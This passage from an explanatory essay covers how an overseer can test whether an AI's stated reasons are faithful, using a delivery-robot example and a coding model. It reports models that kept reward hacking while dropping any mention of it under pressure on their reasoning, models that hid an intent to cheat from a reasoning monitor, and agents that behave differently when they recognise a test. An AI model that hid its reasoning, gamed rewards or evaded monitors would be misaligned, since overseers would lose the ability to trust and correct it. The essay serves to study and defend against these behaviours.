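If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. Because hacking-related words dropped sharply, anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the model was improving.

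In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, although it compares only two runs. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, describes earlier experiments by Baker and colleagues that support this conclusion. In those experiments, a second model monitored the first model's reasoning, and under too much training pressure the first model learned to hide its intention to cheat.

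Some models may also be able to do this more easily than others. Cheng reports that in October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scored higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well models can control their chains of thought. The more control a model has, the less an overseer can conclude from what its reasoning leaves out.

### Testing the delivery robot's explanation

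Since neither a fitted model nor a written reason is certain to reflect what drove the behaviour, the overseer needs a way to check it. Suppose the delivery robot is now a trained network and says that it took loop B because the door on corridor A was locked. She can test this in four steps:

1. Write down what the explanation predicts.
2. Remove the stated reason and see whether the behaviour changes.
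3. Repeat the test in situations that the robot did not choose.
4. Compare the explanation with one from a system that the robot's designer does not control.

The prediction is that the robot will take A when the door is open, as long as A costs less than B. She should write this down before the test, because almost any route can seem reasonable afterwards. She then unlocks the door. She fills A with cleaning equipment, which raises its cost from 4 to 6, still below B's 7. Finally, she leaves the equipment in place and removes the scanner from B.

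Training may have left the robot behaving as if the scanner paid 5, as if it paid 2, or as if it paid nothing. These are the routes it would take:

| Situation | Predicted route | Pays nothing | Pays 2 | Pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | A | A | A | B |
| Door open, A costs 6 | A | A | B | B |
| Door open, A costs 6, no scanner | A | A | A | A |

A reward of 5 appears as soon as she opens the door, and the last row confirms that the robot's other reason involves the scanner.

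With that payment, the locked door and the scanner are each enough to send the robot round the loop. If she changed one detail at a time, as in the example about Jordan, the decision would stay the same each time, and an explanation that mentioned neither detail would pass as faithful. She therefore has to change some details together.

A payment of 2 changes the robot's choice only when the two routes have similar costs, so she needs test situations that the robot didn't choose. If the robot or its designer picked the tests, A could be much the better route in all of them.

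The same example shows why a useful explanation can still hide a wrong objective. Someone who knew only that the robot had taken B might predict B in all three situations. With a payment of 2, they would be right once. Someone who had also heard about the door would predict A and be right twice, so the explanation has a simulatability gain of one third even though it leaves out the scanner. With a payment of 5, the same explanation would make the predictions worse, with a gain of minus one third.

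For the fourth step, another team could learn rules from records of the robot's trips. The team should choose its own terms and records, because a designer could hide the scanner by leaving it off the list of terms or by supplying only trips from days when the door was locked. If the robot's explanation mentions doors and the team's rules include scanners, the overseer still doesn't know which account is right, but she knows what to remove next. Agreement between the two accounts is less informative if both rely on the same terms or the same trips.

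| Test | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the stated reason | Another reason that is strong enough by itself | A reason too weak to change this choice |
| Changing several details together | Two reasons that are each enough | Details that nobody thought to change |
| Situations the agent did not choose | An explanation that fits only the original case | Faults that appear only in other situations |
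| An independent explainer | Reasons that the agent or designer left out | Anything that neither explainer has a word for |

An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass all of these tests. The overseer can make them harder to recognise by mixing them in with ordinary deliveries.

The procedure also works for a language model. Suppose a model that writes code says it has fixed a program so that it sorts any list. The overseer can predict that the program will sort lists the model has never seen, and test this by writing some and running the program on them. If the program works only on the original examples, the model has taken a shortcut, whether or not its reasoning mentioned one. This test would catch many of the silent hacks in Google's training run, because it checks the program's output instead of the model's reasoning.

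Language models are easier to test than robots in one respect, since the overseer can change one detail of a prompt and run both versions many times. She needs repeated runs because the model's answers can vary at random. If a model chooses one answer 60% of the time, a different answer on one run after she removes the stated reason could easily be chance. She needs to compare how often it gives each answer before and after the change.

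### Whether anyone has tried reconciliation on a language model

The evidence that short, true updates help people understand a plan comes from planning agents, mostly in the rescue game, where the researchers had written down both models. The figures for hints, edited reasoning and silent hacks come from experiments on language models, in which nobody searched for the smallest set of facts that would correct an overseer's understanding. The studies of Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban fall between these two groups because they used game simulators that a user couldn't read.

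Some systems combine model reconciliation with language models, but they use the language model to explain another system rather than itself. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, the language model searches the robot's databases and its list of preconditions. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a system in which a language model handles the conversation and the robot's own model stays in a standard planning language. In both cases, the robot still has a written model, so a programmer can check the language model's statements about the robot against it.

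*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to applying the idea to the language model itself. It proposes that a language model should track what a user knows and misunderstands, and use this to help the user understand the model better. This aim is very similar to that of reconciling $M^H$ with $M^R$. But the language model has no $M^R$ that anyone can read, so nothing guarantees that the user's new understanding is more accurate than the old one.

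There appears to be no published test of model reconciliation on a language model's own objective. Researchers could run one by deliberately adding an unwanted term to a model's training reward and confirming from its behaviour that it had learned the term. They could then give people a false description of the model and have it explain a surprising choice to them. The researchers could check whether the model's explanations mentioned the added term, and whether people could then predict what the model would do in a new situation.
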